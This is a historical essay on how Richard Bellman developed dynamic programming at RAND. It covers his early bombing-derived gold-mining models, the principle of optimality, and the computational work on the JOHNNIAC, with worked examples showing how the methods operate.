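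The form of the solution impressed Bellman more than the solution itself. He recalled that it was easiest to state as a decision instead of a function, which he had never seen before. According to Klein, this led him in the summer of 1951 to look for solutions by improving policies directly, a method he later called approximation in policy space. By 1955 he was telling readers that an expression for the function f was relatively unimportant and that they had really wanted the rule for choosing.

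### A third choice

In September 1952, Samuel Karlin and Hal Shapiro, two mathematicians at RAND, showed in a research memorandum that the rule "choose the highest ratio of expected gain to expected loss" does not hold for sequential decisions in general. According to Klein, Bellman hoped that simple models would reveal a broad principle, comparable to the principle of least action in physics, that he could apply to harder problems, and the rule's simplicity had made it an obvious candidate.

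Klein describes Bellman and Lehman's counterexample as a problem with three mines. That can't be right if the mines are separate, because they proved the rule for any number of separate mines. In their account, the counterexample has two mines and three choices. In the three-choice problem they go on to study, the third choice takes gold from both mines on one trip, as a bomber might attack two targets on one flight.

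A made-up example shows how such a choice can make the rule fail. Suppose each mine holds 100 units. A trip to one mine has a 0.8 chance of emptying it, and a combined trip has a 0.7 chance of emptying both. The ratio is 80/0.2 = 400 for a single mine and 140/0.3, or about 467, for the combined trip. The rule therefore favours the combined trip, which yields 140 units on average, even though visiting one mine and then the other yields an average of 80 + 0.8 × 80 = 144.

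When the mines are separate, a trip to one leaves the gold in the other alone, and the owner only has to choose the order of the trips. A combined trip takes gold that the single trips would have collected, so the owner now has to decide which trips to make. Swapping neighbouring trips can't settle this, because it only compares different orders of the same trips.

Comparing ratios failed in a more complicated way in Karlin and Shapiro's example. Each possible pair of stocks can be plotted as a point on a plane and labeled with the best choice for that pair. If comparing three ratios were enough to find the best choice, the plane would divide into at most three regions, one for each choice. Karlin and Shapiro found figures for which it divides into four.

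Bellman says that he, Karlin and Shapiro tried very hard to solve the general case, but that, as with a problem in number theory, the solution seemed close and stayed out of reach. A continuous version, in which the machine works in tiny steps, was easier, and from it he saw why the original was so hard. Even in that version, Bellman and Lehman found that with three choices, comparing ratios gives only one of the two boundaries between regions, and they could find no simple description of the other.

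The failure limits what a planner could have taken from the work. For two separate targets, the rule needs only a few multiplications, and a staff officer could have applied it with a slide rule. Adding the option of a flight that could hit both targets makes the rule unreliable. The functional equation still holds, with a third line for the third choice, but the planner would have to solve it numerically, state by state. The way of setting up the equation did carry over from one problem to the next, and Bellman made it the basis of his general theory.

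### The name

Bellman's best-known story about these years is about how he named dynamic programming. In the version that Dreyfus excerpted, he spent the autumn of 1950 at RAND, where his first task was to find a name for multistage decision processes. Bellman wrote that Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had a pathological hatred of the word "research" and would probably like "mathematical" even less. The Air Force paid RAND, and Wilson was in effect its head, so Bellman wanted to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics. He settled on "dynamic programming", which he described as something "not even a Congressman could object to". He chose "programming" because it suggested planning, and "dynamic" because it suggested change over time and nobody could use it as an insult.

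This can't have happened as Bellman told it, because Charles E. Wilson became Secretary of Defense only on 28 January 1953, according to the Department of Defense's short biography, *Charles E. Wilson*. George Marshall was Secretary in the autumn of 1950, and Robert Lovett succeeded him, serving from September 1951 to January 1953, according to the department's *Robert A. Lovett*. Bellman may have been wrong about the year, since Klein describes a 1951 memorandum as an account of a method that Bellman had not yet named. But a later date doesn't make the story fit, because the name was already in the title of the paper that introduced the method to the public, *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Klein records that von Neumann sent the paper to the National Academy of Sciences in June 1952, when Lovett was still in office.

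A second Charles E. Wilson was in Washington at about the time Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming". The Truman Library's *Charles E. Wilson Taking the Oath of Office* shows a former president of General Electric becoming director of the Office of Defense Mobilization under President Truman. Bellman could have confused the two men when he wrote his autobiography, but there is no evidence that he did, and this Wilson was neither Secretary of Defense nor in charge of the Air Force. Another possibility is that Bellman defended the name to officials after 1953 and later remembered this as his reason for choosing it.

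In any case, the name can be explained without Wilson. The military already used "programming" to mean drawing up plans, and Bellman had met George Dantzig and his linear programming at RAND in the summer of 1948. "Dynamic" distinguished Bellman's problems, in which decisions were spread over time, from Dantzig's. "Planning" was the natural alternative, but Bellman says only that it was not a good word "for various reasons". Klein points out that Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism.

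It was also normal at RAND to choose words to suit the client. In 1947 Arthur Raymond, the head of engineering at Douglas, told the Army Air Forces that their contract was for planning, not research, although the wording in the contract was "scientific study and research".

Bellman's story that he presented mathematics to the Air Force as planning is still useful evidence of how he saw his own work. If he says he needed cover for mathematics, he thought of himself as doing mathematics, which supports describing dynamic programming as theory. But the statement is late and comes from an autobiography that Dreyfus describes as full of entertaining anecdotes. The gold-mining papers also used the opposite disguise, presenting bombing to mathematicians as a puzzle.

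Bellman's decision to join RAND full-time in September 1952 is better evidence than the anecdote. He gave up a post at Stanford that was secure for another thirty-eight years, and with it the chance to work on number theory, which he had wanted to do since he was sixteen. By his own account, he saw two dangers at RAND, too much research with too little application and the reverse, and was confident he could avoid both.

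### Did the Air Force act on the rule?

No source reports that Air Force planners used the gold-mining rule. Klein's point that the Air Force wanted rules of action is a good reason to expect it to have been interested, since its commanders cared more about how to do the most damage than about exactly how much they would do. But she cites no briefing, target list or order based on the rule. Planners may have used it in documents that are still secret, so the lack of evidence isn't conclusive.

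The multi-strike work came just as RAND was losing faith in the broad systems analysis that had produced it. Paxson's study had recommended large numbers of cheap, Second World War-type bombers because they did the most damage per dollar. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a faster and more advanced aircraft, hated the recommendation. A second large study, on air defence, also failed to produce a workable general method. After finishing it in 1951, RAND gave up this approach and turned to narrower questions, such as where to base the bombers. Hounshell credits these narrower studies with RAND's real influence on the Air Force.

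The study also assumed that bombs were scarce, which was unlikely to remain true. Quade recalled that the bombers in the study, the future B-52s, were six to eight years from service, and that by then the country could have built all the bombs it needed. A rule for making the best use of a few bombs would then have mattered less.

The wrong denominators are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Bellman published the faulty rule in 1954 and again in 1955, and a planner who had tried it on a few cases would probably have noticed that it gives too little weight to the chance of losing the bomber. Klein mentions a much later article in *Naval Research Logistics* that took the mining story literally and worked out how to move delicate equipment between real mines.

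## Bellman's general theory and its theorems, 1952–1957

When Bellman joined RAND full-time in 1952, he set out to put dynamic programming on a rigorous basis. In the recollections that Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman says he noticed that he was repeatedly using one technique to derive functional equations, and decided to name it. Over the next five years, he and his colleagues proved theorems about these equations. This work is the best evidence for describing dynamic programming as theory.

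### The principle of optimality

Bellman called the technique the principle of optimality. In an optimal plan, the decisions after the first must be the best ones for the state that the first produces. Suppose a manager has the best possible ten-week plan but could improve its last nine weeks, given where the first week leaves the firm. That improvement would raise the total without changing the first week, so the original plan wasn't the best.

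Oliver Gross, a mathematician at RAND, objected that the principle was not rigorous. Bellman answered that it wasn't even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition. The imprecision can cause trouble because the argument only works if the state includes everything that matters to later decisions. Suppose the owner of the gold mines owes a lender 50 units of gold and cares only about paying in full. If he has already brought up 45, he should choose the safest trip that yields 5 more. If he has brought up nothing, he may need a riskier trip, even with the same gold left in the ground. The state must then include the gold he has brought up as well as the gold still in the ground.

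Bellman and Lehman handled goals of this kind by adding a third quantity to the state, the gold already mined. An owner who wants the highest expected return doesn't need this quantity. *Some Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) gave this as a reason to regard expected return as perhaps the most important goal, so mathematical convenience had some influence on the goal Bellman gave his imagined decision maker. Reviewing Bellman's 1957 book for *Economica*, F. G. Foster complained that Bellman never clearly stated which processes the principle covers and gave no example of one that it doesn't (review reproduced in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*).

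### Four equations and few solutions

Bellman presented the general theory in an address to the American Mathematical Society in Laramie, Wyoming. The society's *Bulletin* dates the talk to September 1953, probably by mistake, since Bellman gave the date as 2 September 1954 in the typescript he issued in July 1954.

In the address, Bellman scores a process only by its final state. Returns collected along the way fit into this scheme if the state includes their running total. Let x be the state and fₙ(x) the best score the decision maker can reach from x with n decisions left. The theory then has four basic equations.

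- Without chance: fₙ(x) = the largest value of fₙ₋₁(next state), over all permitted decisions.
- With chance: fₙ(x) = the largest expected value of fₙ₋₁(next state).
- With no last stage: f(x) = the largest expected value of f(next state).
- In continuous time: f(x; s + t) = the largest value of f(x′; t), where x′ is the state after time s, over all ways of acting during that time.

The first two describe processes that have a final decision to work backward from. In continuous time the decision maker acts at every instant, and a best plan may not exist, just as there is no largest number below 1. Bellman therefore began with the value that plans can approach and left whether a best plan exists to be proved separately. He didn't cover continuous processes that involve chance, because they raised conceptual questions that nobody had fully resolved.

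Such an equation takes only a few lines to write down but is hard to solve. Bellman told the mathematicians that most of his equations were "analytically intransigent", meaning that they yield no formula for f. A year earlier, Bellman and Lehman had counted only a handful that anyone had completely solved. In *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1953) joked that the equations shared the "resolute and impartial insolubility" of most equations from applications. Instead of formulas, he offered proofs that a solution exists, facts about the shape of the best policy, and methods of approximation.

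Bellman also took the theory to practitioners. *Some Applications of the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) explained it to readers of the American operations research society's journal through an allocation problem without chance and a gold-mining problem with it. The mathematicians in Laramie heard about both problems, but also about eigenvalues, a topic in the theory of differential equations, and about a game in which each player tries to ruin the other.

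### Processes with no last stage

Bellman studied processes that never end because they simplify the mathematics, though he conceded that an unlimited number of operations is meaningless in practice. A planner with ten stages to go needs ten functions, one for each number of stages remaining. In an endless process the number remaining never changes, so the planner needs only one function, and a best policy can stay the same at every stage.

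His standard example was the repeated division of a sum of money x between two uses. The investor puts y into the first use, which returns g(y) and leaves ay to use again, and the rest into the second, which returns h(x − y) and leaves b(x − y). Both a and b are less than 1, so the money runs down. The equation for the best total return is

f(x) = the largest value of g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y)), for y from 0 to x.

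Suppose each dollar in a "quick" use returns 60 cents and leaves 50 cents to use again, while each dollar in a "slow" use returns 40 cents and leaves 80 cents. An investor with one stage left should choose the quick use. The table shows what happens with more stages.

| Stages left | Best total return per dollar | Best use now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | Quick |
| 2 | $0.90 | Quick |
| 3 | $1.12 | Slow |
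| 5 | $1.44 | Slow |
| 10 | $1.82 | Slow |
| 20 | $1.98 | Slow |
| No limit | $2.00 | Slow |

The endless process approximates a long one well. Each use leaves at most 80 per cent of the money, so no more than 1.2 cents of the original dollar can remain after 20 stages. Money earns at most twice its value, so everything after the twentieth stage is worth less than 2.4 cents. The approximation is poor near the end of a real process, where an investor following the endless policy would still choose the slow use when he should have switched.

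Bellman proved that the totals for 1, 2, 3 and more stages rise towards a limit, and that the limit satisfies the equation. He also proved that, under certain conditions, no other function satisfies it. He thought this uniqueness mattered to economists as well as mathematicians. In the example, the function 2x satisfies the equation, but so does 2x + 7, because the 7 appears on both sides. Someone who solved the equation without the condition that investing nothing returns nothing could therefore get a figure that no investor could achieve.

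For the gold-mining equation, Bellman and Lehman relied on the risk of breakdown instead. In the earlier example, the machine has at least a 20 per cent chance of breaking on any trip, so each round of calculation shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a fifth. In both problems, a finite calculation can approximate the endless process as closely as the planner likes, and the planner can work out in advance how many rounds are needed. The general equations in the 1954 address need further conditions to guarantee this.

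Some of the theorems also describe the investor's best choices. Bellman proved that if each extra dollar in a use earns more than the one before, the investor should put everything into one use at each stage. If each extra dollar earns less, then the more stages remain, the more he should put into the use that preserves more of the money. Bellman thought this second result was useful in practice, because the best split for one, two or even three stages is easy to calculate and gives a first estimate for a longer process.

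### Guessing a policy instead of a value

The usual way to solve an equation like the investor's is successive approximation. The solver guesses f, puts the guess into the right-hand side, calculates a new f and repeats. Bellman proposed a second way, which he first called approximation in strategy space and later approximation in policy space. The solver guesses a policy, calculates what the investor would earn by following it forever, and uses the result as the first f.

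In the investment example, "always quick" is a reasonable first guess. It earns 60 cents, then 30, then 15 and so on, for a total of $1.20 per dollar. The table compares it with two other first guesses.

| Round | Start from the one-stage return | Start from an arbitrary guess of $3 | Start from "always quick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| 1 | $0.90 | $2.80 | $1.36 |
| 2 | $1.12 | $2.64 | $1.49 |
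| 3 | $1.30 | $2.51 | $1.59 |

All three approach $2.00. The middle column does so from above, so an investor who stopped early would expect more than any policy can earn. The last column never falls, and Bellman showed that this holds for any guessed policy. Let y₁ be the split that the policy prescribes and f₁ the function that gives its earnings. Then

f₁(x) = g(y₁) + h(x − y₁) + f₁(ay₁ + b(x − y₁)).

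The next function, f₂, is the largest value of the same expression over all possible splits. Since y₁ is one of them, f₂ cannot be smaller than f₁. The next round uses f₂ instead of f₁ to value the remaining money, which cannot lower the total, so f₃ cannot be smaller than f₂, and so on. If f₂ equals f₁, then f₁ already satisfies the equation and the guessed policy was the best.

In his address, Bellman called guessing a policy simpler, more natural and more practical in applications than guessing f, partly because people with experience of a problem usually have some idea of what to do, but not of what the best policy would be worth. The best policy for a simplified model can also serve as the first guess for a more realistic one. In his 1953 paper, Bellman called this the whole point of solving a simple model.

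But Bellman published no comparison of working times in either paper, and the advantage is smaller than it sounds. The first column of the table never falls either, because returns in this problem are never negative. Bellman calculated the full return only for the first guess. After one round the best choice is already "always slow", whose full return is $2.00, the exact answer. Ronald Howard later calculated the full return of every improved policy and called the method policy iteration.

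The 1953 paper also contains computed results. Bellman assumed S-shaped returns, which start small, rise quickly and then level off, and plotted the best return and the best split for different sums of money. The best return rises smoothly, but the best split jumps. Bellman suspected that a policy without the jumps would earn almost as much, but said he hadn't verified it.

### A gold mine no bomber could attack

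In the gold-mining example, the machine alternates between Anaconda and Bonanza. Bellman and Lehman also studied a continuous version, which can be pictured as ever shorter trips, each with less gold and less risk. The machine then alternates so fast that it is in effect working in both mines at once. If it extracts gold at the same rate in each, it splits its effort equally.

Bellman and Lehman found the discrete problem too intricate, so they introduced a continuous version in the hope of at least approximating the discrete problem's solutions. They could solve the continuous problems with a variant of the calculus of variations, the classical theory of finding the best curve instead of the best number. They solved versions with two choices and with three, and a two-choice version with a time limit.

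Klein points out that the continuous machine has properties no bomber could have. It can divide into fractions that work at several targets at once, and the fractions can change instantly. A fleet of bombers could split up, but its aircraft don't all survive or crash together, as the parts of a single machine do. A bomber either drops its atomic bomb or doesn't, so a trip with a tiny yield doesn't make sense. The problem came from bombing, but by this stage Bellman and Lehman were changing it to suit the mathematics.

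### A new route to the calculus of variations

The continuous work led Bellman to treat the calculus of variations as a decision problem. Suppose a plant has 100 tonnes of fuel for ten days, and its daily output is the square root of the fuel it burns that day. The classical method is to find a complete schedule of burning, which here is ten tonnes a day. Bellman instead looked for the best rate as a function of the fuel and the time left, which here is the remaining fuel divided by the remaining days.

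The schedule and the policy agree if all goes well. But suppose a fire on the fourth evening destroys 30 of the 60 tonnes left. The schedule still calls for ten tonnes a day, so the fuel runs out after three days, with an output of about 9.5. The policy calls for five tonnes a day, which yields about 13.4 over the remaining six days. An engineer using the classical method could work out a new schedule after the fire, but the policy already gives the new daily amount.

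To find such a policy, Bellman let f(c, t) be the best total return when the state is c and the time left is t. If the decision maker acts at rate v, returns come in at rate F(c, v) and the state changes at rate G(c, v). Applying the principle of optimality to a first interval and letting its length shrink to zero gives

∂f/∂t = the largest value, over v, of F(c, v) + G(c, v) × ∂f/∂c.

The left side is the value of a little more time. On the right, the decision maker weighs a decision's immediate return against its effect on the state. For the plant, F is √v and G is −v, because burning fuel reduces the stock. The solution is f = √(ct), with v = c/t.

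Bellman showed that his equation leads back to the Euler equation, the main condition of the classical theory, so the two methods agree where both apply. He stated that he was proceeding formally, assuming that a maximum exists and that the functions are as smooth as the calculation needs. His method also handles limits on the decision better. If the plant cannot burn more than eight tonnes a day, the solver compares fewer values of v. In the classical method, such limits turn some of the equations into inequalities.

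Bellman said he came to this subject reluctantly. In the passages that Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman describes filling hundreds of pages with variational problems from economics and engineering and finding that a small change in a problem could change the whole structure of its solution. He concluded that no elegant general method would ever solve these problems and that anyone who wanted numerical solutions needed another tool. He had developed dynamic programming for decisions involving chance and hadn't thought of using it for deterministic processes. He later felt he should have seen the connection several years earlier.

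### An inventory problem solved by proof

Stock control is an example of what Bellman's theorems could do for a manager. In *On the Optimal Inventory Equation*, Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1954) announced solutions to a version of the problem that Arrow, Harris and Marschak had posed. The manager buys stock in advance at k dollars a unit. If demand exceeds the stock, he has to buy the missing units at a higher price, p. A discount factor α again reduces later costs. He pays nothing for storage, so the only drawback of holding stock is that he spends the money earlier.

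They proved that the best policy has the same form for every distribution of demand. There is a fixed level of stock. If the manager has less, he should order up to that level, and if he has more, he should order nothing. The proof depends on the value of one extra unit. A manager who is about to order anyway saves exactly k dollars if he finds another unit on the shelf. Putting this into the condition for the lowest cost gives the level directly, as the stock for which

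the probability that demand does not exceed the stock = (αp − k)/(α(p − k)).

Suppose a part costs $10 if ordered in advance and $12 if ordered in a rush, and α is 0.98. The manager should hold enough stock to meet demand in about 90 per cent of periods, or 96 per cent if the rush price is $15. A manager with records of past demand could read the right level off a list, without using a computer or solving a functional equation.

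The result is even more useful to a manager with many products, because under these costs each product's level doesn't depend on the stocks of the others. For three products with a hundred possible stock levels each, the theorem replaces a table of a million entries with three numbers.

The 1955 paper shows that when costs are proportional to the amount ordered, the best reordering point equals the maximum stock, so every shortfall triggers an order. Klein describes this as a proof that the two-bin policy is best, which is true only in a limited sense because the two bins are then the same. Separating the two levels makes sense when each order has a fixed cost, which Bellman and colleagues called "red tape". They announced that a two-bin policy is also best with this fixed cost, as long as the shortage penalty stays proportional, but left the proof for a later paper.

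These theorems assume simple costs partly because simple costs allow proofs. Bellman and colleagues expected the solution for arbitrary costs to be complicated, and nobody had found one. Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1955), in the full version of *On the Optimal Inventory Equation*, said that a cost criterion should be "both realistic and analytically malleable". A storekeeper with high storage charges, or with orders that took months to arrive, could have relied on their rule only if his problem was close enough to theirs. Klein names no depot that adopted it.

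### What Bellman said he wanted

In the recollections that Dreyfus selected, Bellman wrote that he spent a great deal of time on "mostly fruitless" analysis of simple models before he was ready to use dynamic programming to get numerical answers. Mathematicians of his generation learned to scorn numerical work as "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician", and he had never been interested in it himself. He places his turn to numerical work after about 1954 and attributes much of it to the development of digital computers. Before they were freely available, he found it uninteresting to invent algorithms that nobody could run.

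In his own papers, Bellman's interest in numbers appears earlier. Klein reproduces a passage from a 1951 RAND memorandum in which Bellman describes his recurrences as very useful for computation as well as for theory. In August 1953 Bellman wrote that a theory with pretensions of application "stands or falls upon its ability to produce numbers". He used almost the same words in his autobiography, but there he said he had learned this from working with computers.

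The early remarks are biased too. Bellman wrote the 1951 memorandum for an Air Force-funded project and the 1953 paper for a symposium on numerical methods, and both audiences would have expected to hear about computation. He might have said that numbers mattered while spending most of his time on proofs. But the 1953 paper includes computed curves, so he can't have been as indifferent to computation as he later claimed. The word "fruitless" also applies to his analysis of particular models, not to the principle of optimality or the idea of a policy, which he went on using.

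Bellman himself warned against neat histories of this kind. He wrote that once we know how things turned out, it is easy to find convincing arguments for why they had to turn out that way, and he compared such explanations to Monday-morning quarterbacking. His account of a mathematician who gradually learned to respect numbers may be one of them. Evidence from the time fits better with his stated reason for joining RAND, to combine research with application.

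### The book of 1957

Bellman collected most of this work in *Dynamic Programming*, which Princeton University Press published in 1957. In the preface he describes the book as an introduction to the mathematical theory of multistage decision processes. The publisher's page for the *Preface* lists the chapters with their page numbers, which show roughly how much space each topic gets.

| Subject | Chapters | Pages |
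|---|---|---|
| Allocation, discrete gold mining, inventory and production bottlenecks | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 150 |
| General structure, existence and uniqueness | 3, 4 | 71 |
| Continuous gold mining | 8 | 23 |
| Calculus of variations, games and Markov decision processes | 9, 10, 11 | 93 |

Planning problems take up almost half of the 337 pages of Bellman's book, but the chapters on them are also full of theorems. The first chapter, on allocation, includes proofs of existence and uniqueness. About a quarter of the book consists of exercises and research problems, on subjects from missile design to crossing a desert by jeep. Bellman promised a second volume at a higher mathematical level.

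The reviewers quoted on MacTutor disagreed about what kind of book Bellman's was. Preston Hammer, in *Science*, thought it was not primarily about mathematics, because Bellman developed his mathematics in response to problems in business, war and engineering. The statistician Jack Kiefer, who co-wrote the Cornell inventory papers, described it as a collection of methods, existence and uniqueness theorems, and examples. He thought the functional equations were easy to write down and the real problem was solving them. Foster doubted that anyone could expect a pleasing analytic solution except under "excessively simplified conditions".

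John Danskin, writing in *Operations Research* in 1959, called Bellman's book the most important on mathematical methods in the field for several years, but thought Bellman claimed too much. In a great many places, Danskin wrote, Bellman introduces a problem as if he had solved it, sets up the equations, and then explains that a large enough machine could solve them with suitable approximations.

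## Getting numbers from computers, 1953–1962

In 1959, Danskin complained that Bellman kept leaving his problems to some large enough machine. Bellman and his colleagues at RAND had already published computed solutions by then, but these were for problems whose state was one or two numbers. Danskin had a point about problems with three, because their tables were too large for the machines.

### Curves from 1953

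Some of Bellman's earliest computed results are the curves at the back of his August 1953 paper on computation. They show the returns from repeatedly dividing a sum of money between two uses. Bellman chose a return of e^(−10/y) for y units put into the first use, and a similar formula for the second. In the first use, two units return less than 0.01, ten return 0.37 and fifty return 0.82. One of the uses leaves 80 per cent of the money for the next stage and the other leaves 90 per cent. He plotted the highest total return for one stage, two stages and an unlimited number of stages.

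Bellman doesn't say who or what did the arithmetic. With fifty possible sums of money, one round takes about 1,300 additions and comparisons, a few days' work for someone with a desk calculator and a table of exponentials. The endless process might take twenty rounds. People did calculations of that size by hand, and George Dantzig's Air Force planning group relied on about ten such people, according to Klein. But RAND also had access to several machines, and one of those may have produced the curves. It was probably not the JOHNNIAC, which went into service only in early 1954.

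### The JOHNNIAC

RAND named the JOHNNIAC after John von Neumann and based it on his design for a machine at Princeton. *The JOHNNIAC in 1955*, a page by INFORMS, the American operations research society, describes it as one of six such machines, each built by hand and with its own peculiarities.

Memory was the weak point of the whole family of computers. John Williams explained the problem to a RAND vice-president in a June 1953 memo, which Gruenberger reproduces in *History of the JOHNNIAC*. The designers had wanted 1,024 words of memory made from Selectrons, a special kind of vacuum tube, but the manufacturer, RCA, became interested in television and never finished debugging the tube. RAND used Selectrons anyway. According to the Computer History Museum's *Johnniac Selectron Tube*, forty of them together held 256 words of 40 bits.

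A solver needs room for the old table of values, the new table and the program. If the state is one number with 100 possible levels, the two tables take 200 of the 256 words and leave 56 for everything else.

RAND shut the machine down in August 1954 to wait for a magnetic-core memory of 4,096 words, and had it running again in February 1955. These dates come from *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, compiled in 1955. The museum dates the change to 1954, but the survey was written closer to the event. The survey also gives the average time between errors as 15 hours, which matters for long calculations.

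The new memory made serious planning calculations possible. In 1955 two RAND programmers got a linear programming package working on the JOHNNIAC, and Dantzig remembered that as the year he could finally rely on computers for large problems. Dynamic programming probably followed the same timetable. By 1957 Stuart Dreyfus, whom Klein describes as Bellman's coder and co-author, had enough experience to write in *Computational Aspects of Dynamic Programming* about difficulties that affected every calculation of this kind. Dreyfus's *Dynamic-programming algorithms and formulations* (1958) discussed four algorithms and applied each to a particular problem.

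### When to start making cars

Bellman and Dreyfus (1958), in *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic Programming Processes*, report a case with all its figures. A planner controls a steel industry and a car industry and wants as many cars as possible over fifteen periods. The state is the stock of steel, s, and the capacity of the steel mills, m. In each period the planner divides the stock into three parts:

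- a units for cars, at most a fifth of the stock
- r units for making more steel, at most the mills' capacity; each unit becomes two
- e units for expanding the mills; each adds 0.4 to capacity.

With n periods left, the largest possible output of cars is then

fₙ(s, m) = the largest value of a + fₙ₋₁(2r, m + 0.4e).

Because everything is proportional, a best decision always lies at a corner of the permitted region. Two of the seven possible corners leave the planner with no new steel, so the machine compares at most five choices in each state.

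The planner starts with one unit of steel and one of capacity.

| Period | Steel | Mill capacity | Steel used for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.14 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.44 | 3.99 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 11.96 | 6.93 | 2.39 |
| 15 | 18.42 | 10.62 | 3.68 |

The best plan is to make no cars for seven periods and then as many as the rules allow, which gives a total of 18.85. Making the maximum number of cars from the beginning, while still investing the rest sensibly, would give about 14.3. The exact timing of the switch matters much less. Starting one period early gives 18.60, and starting one period late gives 18.84. Bellman and Dreyfus tested a different mistake, making cars in the first period only and planning perfectly afterwards, and found that it reduced the total by 8 per cent.

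Linear programming could also have solved this problem. A thirty-period version has 90 unknowns and 120 constraints, which they considered sizable but not formidable. However, the planner would have to repeat the calculation for every combination of initial steel and capacity, whereas the recursion solves for all of them at once.

They were proudest of how they shrank the table. Doubling both the steel and the capacity doubles the output of cars, so the best policy depends only on the ratio between the two. With 100 levels of each quantity, using the ratio cuts the table from 10,000 entries to 200. It also limits the range the table must cover, because the ratio of the smaller quantity to the larger always lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary table would have to cover amounts of steel far larger than the planner starts with, since the stock grows eighteenfold over the fifteen periods.

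Bellman and Dreyfus don't name the machine or give a running time. The computer produced the policy and the total, and someone then followed the policy with a hand calculator to get the figures for each period. Those figures contain small errors and add up to slightly less than the correct total of 18.85. The parameters are round numbers chosen for illustration, so a steel ministry could not have used the answer.

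### The quickest climb

A pilot can climb first and speed up later, do the reverse, or mix the two. In *Application of Dynamic Programming to the Airplane Minimum Time-to-Climb Problem*, Dreyfus and T. F. Cartaino, working at RAND, studied which of these gets an aircraft to a given height and speed soonest. Bellman and Dreyfus gave a chapter of their 1962 book, *Applied Dynamic Programming*, to optimal trajectories.

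The state is the aircraft's height and speed. In the invented example below, the pilot takes off at 300 knots and wants to reach 20,000 feet and 500 knots. Each move adds either 10,000 feet or 100 knots.

| Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Seconds to climb | Seconds to speed up | Best time to goal | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | – | 50 | 50 | Speed up |
| 20,000 | 300 | – | 45 | 95 | Speed up |
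| 10,000 | 500 | 65 | – | 65 | Climb |
| 10,000 | 400 | 70 | 30 | 95 | Speed up |
| 10,000 | 300 | 90 | 25 | 120 | Speed up |
| 0 | 500 | 50 | – | 115 | Climb |
| 0 | 400 | 45 | 40 | 140 | Climb |
| 0 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 160 | Speed up |

At 10,000 feet and 400 knots, for instance, the pilot should speed up, which takes 30 seconds and leaves 65 more, for a total of 95. Climbing takes 70 seconds and leaves 50 more, for a total of 120. From take-off, the best plan is to reach 400 knots, climb halfway, reach 500 knots and then finish the climb. This takes 160 seconds, compared with 245 for doing all the climbing first and 175 for doing all the acceleration first.

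This small grid has only six routes. A grid with 100 heights and 100 speeds has more than 10⁵⁸, but the recursion needs only about 20,000 sums. The solver can also work down one height at a time, printing the best moves along the way and keeping just the row above in memory, so a problem with 10,000 states needs little more memory than one with 100. But the grid is a crude model of flight. The allowed moves rule out a dive, for example, although a pilot can sometimes save time by trading height for speed.

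### Bang-bang control and feedback

The climb is a control problem, in which an engineer steers a physical system instead of dividing up resources. The mathematician Joseph LaSalle was studying how to bring a disturbed system back to rest as fast as possible with a limited restoring force, and his problem helped lead Bellman to control problems. Engineers call it the bang-bang problem because the best control switches between full force one way and full force the other.

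A cart stands 4 metres from its target, and its motor can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. The fastest way to reach the target and stop there is to push at full power for two seconds, which brings the cart halfway and up to 2 metres per second, and then to brake at full power for two seconds. In classical calculus the solver looks for a point where the slope is zero and a small change in the control makes no difference. This problem has no such point, because more force would always help and the motor's limit prevents it. In the recollections that Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman complains about both constraints and what he calls "an excess of linearity".

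Limits on the control help the numerical method, as they did for the plant that rationed its fuel. The computer has fewer controls to try, and for the cart there may be only three: forward, off and back. Limits on the state also help, because they fix the range of states the table has to cover.

Another advantage, according to Klein, is that dynamic programming requires no guessing. The classical equations describe the whole path once the solver knows where the system starts and how fast it is changing at that moment. Usually he knows only where it starts and where it must finish, so he has to guess the initial rate, work out the path, see how far it misses, and guess again. With several variables, he has to correct several guesses at once. Dynamic programming instead starts from the end, where the values are known.

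Other constraints complicate the calculation. If the cart has limited fuel, the best decision also depends on how much is left, so the solver needs a third state variable besides position and speed.

The calculation produces a policy, and Bellman came to see that a policy in a machine is what engineers already called feedback. The cart's policy is to push until its braking distance equals the distance left, and then brake. Suppose the cart reaches the halfway point at only 1 metre per second because the track is wet. Under the original schedule it would now brake for two seconds, which would leave it at the same spot, rolling away from the target. Under the policy it keeps pushing. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) based a general treatment on this connection, emphasizing methods for fast digital computers.

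Klein reproduces a drawing from Bellman's 1961 book that shows a pursuer chasing a rabbit. The pursuer can work out the whole curve beforehand, or glance at the rabbit every so often and turn towards it. The drawing illustrates feedback well, but it doesn't show an optimal policy, since the quickest way to catch a rabbit running in a straight line is to head for a point in front of it.

Feedback also needs measurements. Klein reports that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman credited Bellman with the principle that a controller should compute its action from the state, but saw that engineers often can't observe the whole state. For example, a pilot without an airspeed indicator can't use a table that lists the best move for every height and speed.

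### The curse of dimensionality

With 100 values for each state variable, a table for two variables needs 10,000 entries and a table for three needs a million. The JOHNNIAC's core memory had 4,096 words, and the largest IBM scientific computers of the late 1950s had 32,768. A full table for two variables therefore fitted into the IBM machines but not the JOHNNIAC. A table for three was about 30 times the size of the IBM machines' fast memory and about 240 times the size of the JOHNNIAC's. RAND planned to enlarge the JOHNNIAC's magnetic drum, a slower kind of storage, to 100,000 words, which was still only a tenth of the space needed for three variables.

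Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) wrote in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that, for control problems, dynamic programming was extremely efficient with one variable and feasible with two, but a routine approach ran out of fast memory with three or more.

Computing time can grow even faster than memory. Suppose each state variable has its own decision, also with 100 possible settings, and the machine makes a thousand comparisons a second.

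| State variables | Table entries | Comparisons per stage | Time per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 million | 28 hours |
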